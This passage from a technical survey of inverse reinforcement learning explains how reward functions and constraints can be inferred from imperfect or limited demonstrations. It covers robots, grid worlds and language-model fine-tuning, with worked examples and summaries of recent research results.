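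Another test had the arm circle a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's case of someone who always does the opposite of what she wants. The network handled it without difficulty because the training data showed where the goals really were. Robots that only had to reach the goal scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 with the true reward. The method also recovered almost all the available reward in a grid world with naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners.

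The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching the goal and to 0.02 for picking up and placing an object. When the labelled states left gaps, robots sometimes went instead to places where the network wrongly predicted a high reward.

The demonstrators were all programs, whose goals the researchers could set. An experimenter can also give people a goal, such as landing between two flags, and assume that they try to reach it, but she can't assign their real preferences, such as their taste in lunch. Using the method to infer those preferences would require assuming that people fall short of their own goals in the same way they fall short of assigned ones. If that assumption were wrong, the network could make confident mistakes. For example, if it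 had learned from people who always circled the opposite side, it would send the robot the wrong way for someone who pointed straight at her goal.

### Allowing each person a margin of error

A different approach is to avoid describing the errors at all and only limit their size. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, return to the constraint reading of a demonstration, but give each person some slack. They keep every reward function $r$ that satisfies

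$$r(d_k) \ge \max_{c}\, r(c) - \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $r(d_k)$ is the expected reward of that person's behaviour, $c$ ranges over everything the environment allows, and $\epsilon_k$ is the most she could have fallen short of the best.

Without slack, an observer who thought steak was available would rule out the true tastes of the meat-lover who ordered soup. A slack of 1 allows those tastes, because she values soup at 1 less than steak. It also allows the hypothesis that she avoids meat, so her order no longer distinguishes between the two. But it excludes the diner who values soup at -2 and steak at 0, since soup falls short by 2. A tight enough limit on errors can therefore rule out explanations in which people do the opposite of what they want.

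Slack makes each person's behaviour less informative, but several people can make up for this if they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of surviving reward functions but never grow it, and that under certain conditions the set comes close to the right one even if nobody behaves almost optimally. It is enough that, for each seriously wrong reward function, at least one person's behaviour is further from optimal under that function than her slack allows.

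To test this, they simulated walkers on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals to other parts of the grid. Each walker knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one walker to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted a reward to the walkers' typical behaviour, and nearly all of them made the same mistake at any given portal.

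They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The guarantees depend on setting the slack correctly. Too little slack can eliminate the true reward function, while too much rules out very few alternatives. Setting it correctly means estimating how far the demonstrator fell short, which requires some knowledge of what she wanted. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this requires some way to recognise good performance.

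No amount of slack rules out a reward function that assigns the same reward to everything. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues choose the remaining reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform some baseline behaviour known to be worse. This is another normative assumption, though often an easy one to justify.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. Someone new to a streaming service may watch several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what she enjoys, if the observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

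The first assumption is only that the demonstrator is a no-regret learner, which means that the average reward she loses by not always choosing her best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find good choices for her by copying her most recent one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by copying exceeds her own total loss by at most 1, however long this goes on.

An observer may never learn how a viewer ranks the films she doesn't choose. If she watches a thriller every night, she may think that all films are equally good, or that everything except thrillers is worthless. Both fit her behaviour perfectly, and she has no regret in either case. Any method of inferring her reward function must therefore be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching her for longer doesn't reduce the error. This matters when a service that recommends films to her runs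 out of thrillers and has to suggest something else.

The impossibility applies to what no-regret learning guarantees by itself. A particular viewer might try comedies often enough to reveal that she prefers them to documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a ranking does emerge if her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, because she then keeps choosing worse options at rates that depend on how much worse they are. If $p(a)$ is the share of the time she chooses option $a$, the observer can estimate

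$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(a) + \text{constant}.$$

For example, when $\beta$ = 1, the diner who avoids meat orders soup 66.5% of the time, salad 24.5% and steak 9.0%. The natural logarithms of these shares differ by 1 from each dish to the next, which matches her values of 2, 1 and 0. Her early choices may have been misguided, but they affect the shares less as she learns.

To recover the size of these differences, the observer has to know $\beta$ and assume that the diner eventually learns her true rewards. Someone like Alice, who never learns to expect temptation, doesn't fit that assumption. The method also works only if the diner chooses every option at least once, and it is slow when some choices are rare. With $\beta$ = 5, for example, the same diner would order steak about once in 22,000 meals.

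## Demonstrations shaped by hidden rules and by their setting

A driver who keeps to 100 km/h may love speed but be obeying a limit. A learner that doesn't know about the limit will conclude that she likes driving at 100. Similarly, nothing she does on an empty motorway shows how much room she would leave a cyclist. She makes no mistake in either case, but the learner would attribute the effects of her circumstances to her preferences.

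### Finding the most likely rule

The learners in the earlier cases assumed a set of options and inferred a reward function. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the learner instead knows the reward function and infers which options the person was not free to take. These include anything illegal or physically impossible, so the method doesn't distinguish a speed limit from a weak engine.

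They use the Boltzmann model over whole paths, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward. For a proposed set of constraints $C$ and a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrations,

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{d \in D} \exp(r(d))}{Z(C)^N}$$

if every demonstration obeys $C$, and zero otherwise. $Z(C)$ is the normaliser, summed over only the trajectories that $C$ allows. Since the reward is known, the numerator is the same for every $C$, and a constraint can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking the normaliser. If all constraints are equally likely in advance, the best one removes the trajectories that people would most probably have taken without it, while leaving every demonstration in place.

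Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each of which bans one state, one action or one feature, and add them one at a time:

1. Calculate the probability that someone pursuing the known reward would use each state, action or feature at least once.
2. Set aside any that appear in a demonstration.
3. Ban the most probable of the rest, then recalculate.
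4. Stop when the next ban would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

The last step measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted distributions. Unlike the probability of the data, the divergence doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Adding bans one at a time may miss the best combination, but the chosen bans always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

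Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid, where simulated walkers took short paths from one corner to another. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a banned feature, a banned action and several banned squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because walkers would hardly ever have made that move anyway, and a rule that doesn't change behaviour can't be inferred from it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the algorithm fitted the data closely but added many bans that didn't exist.

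The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then looked for constraints in the walks with it. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and banned three squares that were free. The walks across the empty floor made this test easier than many real cases, since a designer rarely has a record of what people would do without the rule.

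The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If 99 people walk around a lawn and one cuts across it, the algorithm can no longer infer a rule against crossing it.

### A shortcut nobody took

Suppose a walker is crossing a grid three squares wide and two high. She starts at the bottom left and wants to reach the bottom right, and the square between them is lawn. Each step gives her a reward of −1. Four routes visit no square twice, and the last column of the table gives their probabilities when $\beta = 1$ and there is no rule.

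| Route | Steps | Crosses the lawn | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 2 | Yes | 0.711 |
| Onto the lawn, then up and round | 4 | Yes | 0.096 |
| Up, then down across the lawn | 4 | Yes | 0.096 |
| All the way round | 4 | No | 0.096 |

She walks all the way round the lawn. Banning the lawn removes the other three routes and raises the probability of her walk from 0.096 to 1. The divergence falls by 2.34, far more than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main results, so their algorithm would add the ban.

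But perhaps she didn't notice that she could cross the lawn. Then her choice set contained only the long way round, and her walk again has probability 1. A ban and an oversight remove the same three terms from the normaliser, so we can't tell them apart, however many identical walks we observe.

She may also dislike walking on grass. If crossing the lawn costs her an extra $w$, the probability that she goes round is

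$$\frac{1}{1 + 9.39\,e^{-w}},$$

which is 0.94 when $w$ = 5 and more than 0.999 when $w$ = 10. Repeated walks can rule out the milder dislike, because she would sometimes cross by mistake. They hardly count against the stronger one. After 100 walks round the lawn, a dislike of 10 explains the data only about 4% less well than a ban.

Two changes would separate the explanations. Someone could point out the shortcut to her, or fences could lengthen the way round to 20 steps.

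| Why she went round | After someone points out the shortcut | When the way round takes 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The lawn is off limits | Still goes round | Still goes round |
| She dislikes grass ($w$ = 5 or 10) | Still goes round | Crosses |
| She overlooked the shortcut | Crosses | Still goes round |

The second test can only show the minimum strength of her dislike for the lawn, because detecting an even stronger dislike would require an even longer detour.

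Scobee and Sastry assume that the reward is known, which rules out dislike, and that walkers consider every allowed route, which rules out oversight. The first assumption is standard in this field, inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

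The distinction between a ban and a dislike matters most when the robot moves to a new environment. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths. One is worth 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is worth 1 and avoids it. The expert takes the safe path. A learner could explain this choice with a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state, which lowers the first path's value to 0.5. Suppose that in a new environment the unsafe path is worth 2.5 before the penalty and the safe one is worth 0.5. The unsafe path is still worth 1 after the penalty, so a robot that had learned the penalty would take it, while a robot that had learned a ban would avoid it.

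Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches in four small grid worlds. Penalties took fewer samples to learn, and both approaches worked where the learner had trained. The researchers then made movement more random and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Robots with learned penalties entered forbidden squares, while those with learned bans avoided them and still collected about as much reward as the expert. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same risk more generally: a reward modified to include a constraint can reproduce the expert's behaviour but may fail when the environment or the constraints change.

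The experimental results favour inferring a ban because the expert really was obeying one. If the walker only dislikes grass, a robot that never crosses the lawn will take a long detour to fetch her medicine when she would have wanted it to cross. Where crossing could be dangerous, wrongly assuming a ban may be the better error. The harm each error would do can guide how the robot acts, but it doesn't make a ban a more likely explanation of her walk.

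When the reward is unknown too, a learner can avoid some of the danger by staying close to what people have shown. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that its method can guarantee safety from safe demonstrations alone, and that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't. The method uses demonstrations of several tasks and allows only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those in the demonstrations. If danger adds up across features, a mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. However, the learner also avoids safe shortcuts that fall outside the mixture.

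### Treating better options as forbidden

Listing every trajectory is impossible for a walking robot with dozens of joint positions and velocities. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, instead generate a few informative alternatives. They randomly alter the actions in 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration. A model of the robot's movement, learned from the demonstrations, predicts where the altered actions would lead. If the predicted result would score higher than the expert's, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behavior.

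The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert always takes the best course the rules allow, and another course from the same state would score higher. If that other course broke no rule, the expert would not have taken the best course allowed, so it must break a rule at some point. The score has to include the best reward still obtainable afterwards, because otherwise a course could score higher just by postponing penalties.

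In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the learned forbidden area matched the real one by dividing their overlap by the total area the two covered together. The new method averaged 0.707 and the strongest earlier method 0.425, even though the earlier method also had data that could include violations. Robots planning with the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method.

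The researchers also found that, in five simulated walking tasks, 92% to 100% of the altered sequences marked as forbidden did break a real rule at some point. But a learner trained only on those sequences rejected every movement in a separate dataset, although 26% to 77% of those movements were allowed. A better score shows that a sequence breaks a rule somewhere, but not where. The full method therefore adds conditions that treat the demonstrations as allowed and encourage the learned boundary to lie near them. Those conditions alone were too permissive in four of the five tasks.

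The proof fails if the expert overlooked a better route, since the learner would then mark that route as forbidden. The maze experiments couldn't reveal this problem because their demonstrations came from a planning program that knew where the obstacles were. With human demonstrators, the method would infer from the peanut shopper's oversight that buying cheap peanuts is forbidden.

Even a perfect expert's demonstrations may not reveal the rule itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes someone driving through a forest without hitting a tree. She also avoids getting so close to a tree, at such speed, that she can no longer stop or turn away. Engineers call the set of states from which failure is inevitable a backward reachable tube.

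Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who must avoid the trees has the same best policies as one who must avoid the whole tube. The tube includes the trees, and anyone who enters it will hit one, so a driver who avoids either avoids both. Safe demonstrations therefore don't reveal which rule the driver followed, and the researchers show that constraint learning recovers the tube.

This is useful for the same car, because the learned rule warns the robot before a crash becomes unavoidable. But the tube depends on the car's brakes and steering. A heavier car needs more room, so a rule learned from a light one would let it get too close. The same rule would keep a car with better brakes further away than necessary.

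### A cup kept level and a laptop ignored

A setting can also leave preferences untested or make them hard to show. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The robot learns to keep the cup upright, but also that distance from the laptop doesn't matter.

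As with the shopper who never checked the price, each feature has its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably her demonstrations reflect that.

The robot treats wide variation in a feature across demonstrations as a sign that the demonstrator neglected it, but what counts as wide depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who optimise various combinations of features and ignore the rest. This gives the expected range of variation for each feature when people attend to it and when they don't. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best fits the variation it observes, asks for new demonstrations that focus on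 those features, and learns from both batches together.

For the original demonstrations, it assigns a low coefficient to the neglected features and a high one to the others. It reverses these for the new demonstrations, because someone told to concentrate on the laptop may handle the cup less carefully.

In the main simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The four features were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more that focused on whichever features the robot asked about. The researchers used 50,000 trajectories between 5,000 pairs of start and end points. They scored each learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, and repeated everything five times.

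When one feature was missing, asking about the features that varied most for their type led to better rewards than asking about random ones. This was also true with two missing features, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. Height above the table was a partial exception. Demonstrations based on the other three features already did well on it, so a person can neglect a feature without handling it badly.

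### When variation means indifference

The same variation appears when the person attends to a feature but doesn't care about it. Suppose the cup can pass the laptop at any distance between 0 and 1, and all distances are equally common among the possible trajectories. The distances she shows will have a standard deviation of 0.10 if $\beta_i\theta_i$ is 10, and 0.29 if it is zero. As with the shopper and the price, the product is zero whether she forgot the laptop ($\beta_i$ = 0) or has no preference about it ($\theta_i$ = 0).

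The researchers use a language model to make the second case less common. In another version of the simulation, they added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the table, none of which mattered to the demonstrator. GPT-5.2 judged which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the robot asked only about those. The method still did at least as well as random requests. But the filter relies on what people typically want, so it can't detect that a particular user doesn't mind coffee passing over an old laptop. The experiments didn't test such a user, because the simulated demonstrators cared about every relevant feature.

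Asking for more demonstrations may resolve the ambiguity. If an indifferent user is asked to focus on the laptop and keeps passing it at random distances, the robot can infer that her weight on distance from the laptop is near zero. But the request may lead her to keep away from the laptop just to have something to demonstrate. The researchers suggest first asking whether the feature matters.

A feature can also vary little because the setting doesn't let it vary. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, every route may pass it at about the same distance. Simulated demonstrators in the same setting would show little variation whether or not they attended to the laptop, so the measurement couldn't distinguish the two cases. If the simulations had used more varied layouts, the robot could mistake the limited variation in the real demonstrations for careful control and never ask about the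 laptop.

### What changed when the robot named a feature

To test the requests with real people, the researchers had 12 participants guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from people and electronics. Each participant then taught the robot in three conditions, in varying order:

- the robot simply asked for a demonstration;
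- it first performed the movement it had learned;
- it named the feature it was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations of a task where the robot needed to learn about distance from the person and three of a task where it needed to learn about distance from the laptop. They gave 216 demonstrations in all. The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested the request and not the robot's ability to detect what was missing.

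The researchers measured changes in true reward as a share of the range between the best and worst trajectories. True reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 after an unguided request and by 0.016 after the robot performed its movement. The differences between the first figure and the other two were statistically significant.

Most of this gain came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. It gave the named feature a high coefficient only in the third condition, because that was the only condition in which it had told participants what to focus on. Without that weighting, the reward in the third condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that information about a demonstration's focus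 helps a robot learn, but little evidence that naming a feature makes the demonstrations themselves more informative.

Participants did respond to the request. In the task about the person, their average distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did after an unguided request, as we would expect if they had stopped concentrating on that distance. But the standard deviation of distance from the person, the named feature, also rose, from 0.022 to 0.099, even though participants were now attending to it.

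The researchers attribute this to an ambiguous instruction. Some participants showed a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as possible. If a robot combined their demonstrations and applied its usual test, it could conclude that they had neglected the feature it had asked about. The variation was between people, so it might not mislead a robot that learned from one person at a time.

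Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the unguided request. Some found it easier to correct a movement they could see than to act on a description. But participants who watched the robot often misidentified what it needed to learn.

### Choosing where to ask

A learner can change the setting so that the demonstrator's preferences affect what she does, instead of telling her what to think about. Suppose the robot knows that the lawn is open and that the walker has noticed it, but not whether crossing carries an extra penalty of 5 or 10 for her. In the original grid, she goes around the lawn at least 94% of the time with either penalty. If her only options are the two-step shortcut and a ten-step detour, she crosses 95% of the time if the penalty is 5 and 12% if it is 10, so one walk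 in this setting gives the robot as much information about the penalty as many walks in the original grid.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops a method for choosing such settings. The learner has a fixed list of environments that share the expert's reward but differ in where actions lead or where the expert starts. In each round it picks one environment and observes the expert there. The aim is to learn a reward function that works well even in the environment on the list where it does worst.

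For an environment $P$, let $H_P$ be a matrix measuring how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward weights. Directions in which the behaviour wouldn't change are invisible in that environment, however many demonstrations the expert gives. Let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices for the environments used in the first $k$ rounds. The information still to be gained from $P$ is

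$$g_k(P) = \left\| H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \right\|,$$

with the inverse taken only over directions that at least one environment has revealed. This is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward about which earlier demonstrations gave little information. The same quantity also limits how badly the current reward estimate can do in $P$. The environment where the robot has most to learn is therefore also the one where its guarantee is weakest, and the method asks for a demonstration there.

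These matrices depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so the learner begins by cycling through all the environments until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice. After that, the worst loss across the list shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects how long the initial cycle lasts but not this rate. The proof requires the initial cycle to use at most half the rounds and the batch of demonstrations in each round not to be too large.

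For an environment outside the list, the guarantee includes an extra error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. For example, if every garden on the list has a wall around its lawn, the robot can't learn how the walker feels about walking on grass.

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. When all ten environments on a list revealed the same information, choosing among them gave no advantage. Choosing helped most when the list mixed similar environments with unusual ones. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations from a mixed list.

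| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 12.63 |
| Full cycle first, then by information gain | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all of them | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 24.36 |

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with 49 squares and three possible goals. Choosing by information gain from the start worked as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. The version with the initial cycle caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In both experiments, the initial cycle that the proof requires slowed learning, which suggests that the theory is too cautious about how soon the learner can trust its estimate.

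The learner often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block all three goals but leave the rest open, a noisy expert wanders at random, which reveals that the squares she can reach are all worth the same to her. A designer collecting demonstrations would probably discard such a maze because the expert can't show how to complete the task.

The experts in these experiments were all programs that followed the noisy-choice rule exactly, with a noise level the learner knew. The guarantee also assumes that one reward function explains the expert's behaviour everywhere. A walker who dislikes grass fits that assumption, but one who notices the shortcut in some gardens and misses it in others doesn't. Her behaviour would change between gardens for reasons unrelated to her preferences, and the learner would adjust the reward to fit the differences.

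## A language model shown one correct answer among many

Language models also learn from demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with answers from people or stronger models, then train the model to raise the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's choices without inferring the expert's goal.

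The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making the demonstrated answer more probable makes the others less probable in total. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, and the model gives equal probability to three programs. A and B work, but C doesn't. A programmer demonstrates A. If the model stores a separate score for each program and training raises A to 0.6, B and C fall to 0.2 each. B loses as much as C, although B works and the programmer may never have thought of it. Real models share parameters between answers, so training on A may also make a close paraphrase of A more probable, but the objective doesn't require this.

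Losing other answers matters when a model can make several attempts and a checker picks a correct one. Fithian and Skobelev (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, note that both fine-tuning and preference training tend to concentrate a model's output on a few kinds of answer. To counter this, they fine-tune on several attempts at the same problem, removing the earlier attempts from the context so that the model learns to produce each one independently.

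### Every other text in the denominator

Fine-tuning doesn't mention rewards, but Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that its objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. The model gives each possible token a score $Q(s,a)$ and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ = 1, so

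$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a').$$

Inverse Q-learning interprets the scores as predictions of future reward. The reward for a single token is then $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. With no discounting and no extra penalty on the rewards, the objective for one demonstration of $H$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

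The first equality holds because each $V$ subtracted on the left pairs with the token that follows it, and $V$ is zero once the text has ended. Fine-tuning maximises the right-hand side.

This objective assumes that the writer's alternatives were all the complete texts the model could write. Substituting the rewards into the definition of $V$ repeatedly shows that $V(s_0)$ is the logarithm of a sum over these texts, with each contributing the exponential of its total reward. This sum is the Boltzmann normaliser again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers, and the objective treats the writer as having passed over all but one of them.

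An answer's implied reward is therefore the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the sorting example, A's implied reward is 1.10 higher than B's, and B's equals C's. Neither comparison matches what the programmer wanted.

Li and colleagues use the implied reward to train the model further. Adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens would favour short answers, because a log-probability is never positive. They correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning gives each token, so the reward measures what the second half of training changed. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. They altered a correct solution so that it multiplied the regular rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most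 other tokens barely changed.

They tested the method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations and no new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway copy, the range was 40% to 51%. The fine-tuned model's probabilities therefore contain useful information about which tokens are better. However, these tests don't show whether the reward is fair to correct answers that nobody demonstrated.

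### A small class of writers or a small class of marking schemes

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner can do when each question has many correct answers but the training data show only one. The learner aims to answer new questions about as well as the demonstrator, but need not give the same answers. In the simplest case, every answer is either right or wrong, so a reward function specifies which answers to each question are correct. The demonstrator always gives a correct answer.

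Learning anything about new questions requires some prior assumption, and Joshi and colleagues compare two:

- **A small class of demonstrators.** The learner knows a limited set $\Pi$ of ways in which the demonstrator might choose answers. The reward function can be anything.
- **A small class of rewards.** The learner knows a limited set $R$ of marking schemes, one of which is right. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

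If the class $\Pi$ of demonstrators is small, maximum likelihood works well. The learner picks the member of $\Pi$ that makes the demonstrations most probable, and its error is roughly proportional to $\log|\Pi|$ divided by the number of demonstrations.

But a small class of marking schemes can allow an enormous number of demonstrators. If a question has ten correct answers, a demonstrator might choose evenly from any of 1,023 non-empty groups of them. With three such questions, there are more than a billion possible demonstrators, all correct under a single marking scheme. A small class of always-correct demonstrators, however, needs only a small class of marking schemes, because the learner can construct one for each demonstrator that accepts whatever that demonstrator might write. So when demonstrators are always correct, assuming a small class of marking schemes is the weaker assumption.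 It also seems more natural for a task such as mathematics, where it is easier to describe what makes a proof correct than how a particular student will write one.

### An answer nobody showed

Maximum likelihood can fail when only the class of rewards is small. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and the learner considers two marking schemes, a strict one that accepts only A and a lenient one that accepts both. The strict scheme is correct, so every demonstration shows A.

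The learner considers every policy that is always correct under at least one scheme. One such policy answers A to every question. Another answers A to the questions in the training data and B to all others. No demonstration showed B, but this policy is included because the lenient scheme accepts both answers. Both policies give the demonstrations the same probability, so maximum likelihood can select either. If only A is correct, and there are 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally common questions, the policy that switches to B gets at most 1% of questions right.

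More demonstrations help only by covering more of the questions. Joshi and colleagues prove that for any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution of questions under which this policy is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that the likelihood doesn't favor the policy that always answers A over this one, but it doesn't show that training would find this one instead.

### Five correct answers or six

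A natural response is to treat the absence of B as evidence. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses evenly among all correct answers, 100 As have probability 1 under the strict scheme and $2^{-100}$ under the lenient one. This assumption also allows only one way of choosing under each marking scheme, so the class of demonstrators is as small as the class of rewards. The assumption is the Boltzmann model with a very large $\beta$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

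This repair creates a different failure, which Joshi and colleagues demonstrate with a single question. Here is their construction with ten possible answers.

| Marking scheme | Correct answers | Probability of answer 1 if chosen evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter list | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/5 |
| Longer list (true) | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1/6 |

The demonstrator always gives answer 1, which is correct under both schemes. Each demonstration is 1.2 times as probable under the shorter list, so after 20 demonstrations the odds favour the wrong scheme by 38 to 1. Maximum likelihood selects the shorter list after the first demonstration and after every later one. The learner then picks from answers 1 to 5 with equal probability, and only answer 1 is correct, so it is right a fifth of the time. With 1,000 answers on the shorter list and 1,001 on the longer one, it would be right one time in 1,000.

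The error comes from the correct answers that the demonstrator didn't give. The learner expects to see all correct answers equally often, so each additional one makes the scheme fit the demonstration worse. Similarly, extra copies of a route on the right counted against the hypothesis that someone preferred the right. But this demonstrator may have a habit, like a mathematician who always proves a result by induction. If the demonstrator did choose evenly among the correct answers, the learner would eventually see some that rule out the shorter list.

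Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't produce this mistake. A language model doesn't have to spread its probability evenly over a list, so with only one question it would learn to repeat answer 1 and always be right. The theorem shows that shrinking the class of demonstrators in this way is unsafe, but it doesn't show how often real fine-tuning goes wrong for a similar reason. Joshi and colleagues present no experiments on language models.

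### Doubling the weight of the outvoted

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm requires no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. It answers questions one at a time and receives a demonstration after each answer, but no feedback on whether its answer was correct.

A simple version would discard every marking scheme that rejects a demonstration and answer each new question by a vote among the rest. This eventually works, but with 1,024 schemes it may make more than 500 mistakes first, because each demonstration might eliminate only one scheme.

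The better algorithm gives every scheme a weight, starting at 1. For each question, it does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the most support, measured by the total weight of the schemes that accept it.
2. After seeing the demonstration, it sets the weight of every scheme that rejects the demonstrated answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the algorithm's own.
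4. It leaves the weight of schemes that accept both answers unchanged.

Suppose there are eight schemes, each with a weight of 1. Schemes 1 to 5 accept answer A and schemes 5 to 8 accept answer B, so the algorithm answers A. The demonstration shows B. Schemes 1 to 4 lose all their weight, scheme 5 keeps its weight of 1, and schemes 6 to 8 rise to 2 each. The total weight falls from 8 to 7.

The total weight never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the schemes that accept only the demonstrated answer, and step 2 removes at least the weight of the schemes that accept only the algorithm's answer. The algorithm chose the answer with the most support, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds.

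The true scheme accepts every demonstration, so its weight never falls to zero. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, the true scheme rejects its answer and therefore doubles in weight. After $M$ mistakes, the true scheme has weight $2^M$, which can't exceed the total weight at the start, $|R|$. Hence

$$M \le \log_2 |R|.$$

With 1,024 schemes, the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, however many questions it answers. In the eight-scheme example, the algorithm doesn't know whether A was wrong. If A was wrong, the true scheme is one of those whose weight doubled. If A was also correct, the true scheme is scheme 5, and the algorithm made no mistake.

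The algorithm solves both earlier examples without making a mistake. In the strict-or-lenient case, two schemes support A and only one supports B. With the ten answers, both schemes support answer 1, and only one supports each of the others. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the right scheme, and a scheme doesn't lose weight for accepting answers that nobody demonstrated.

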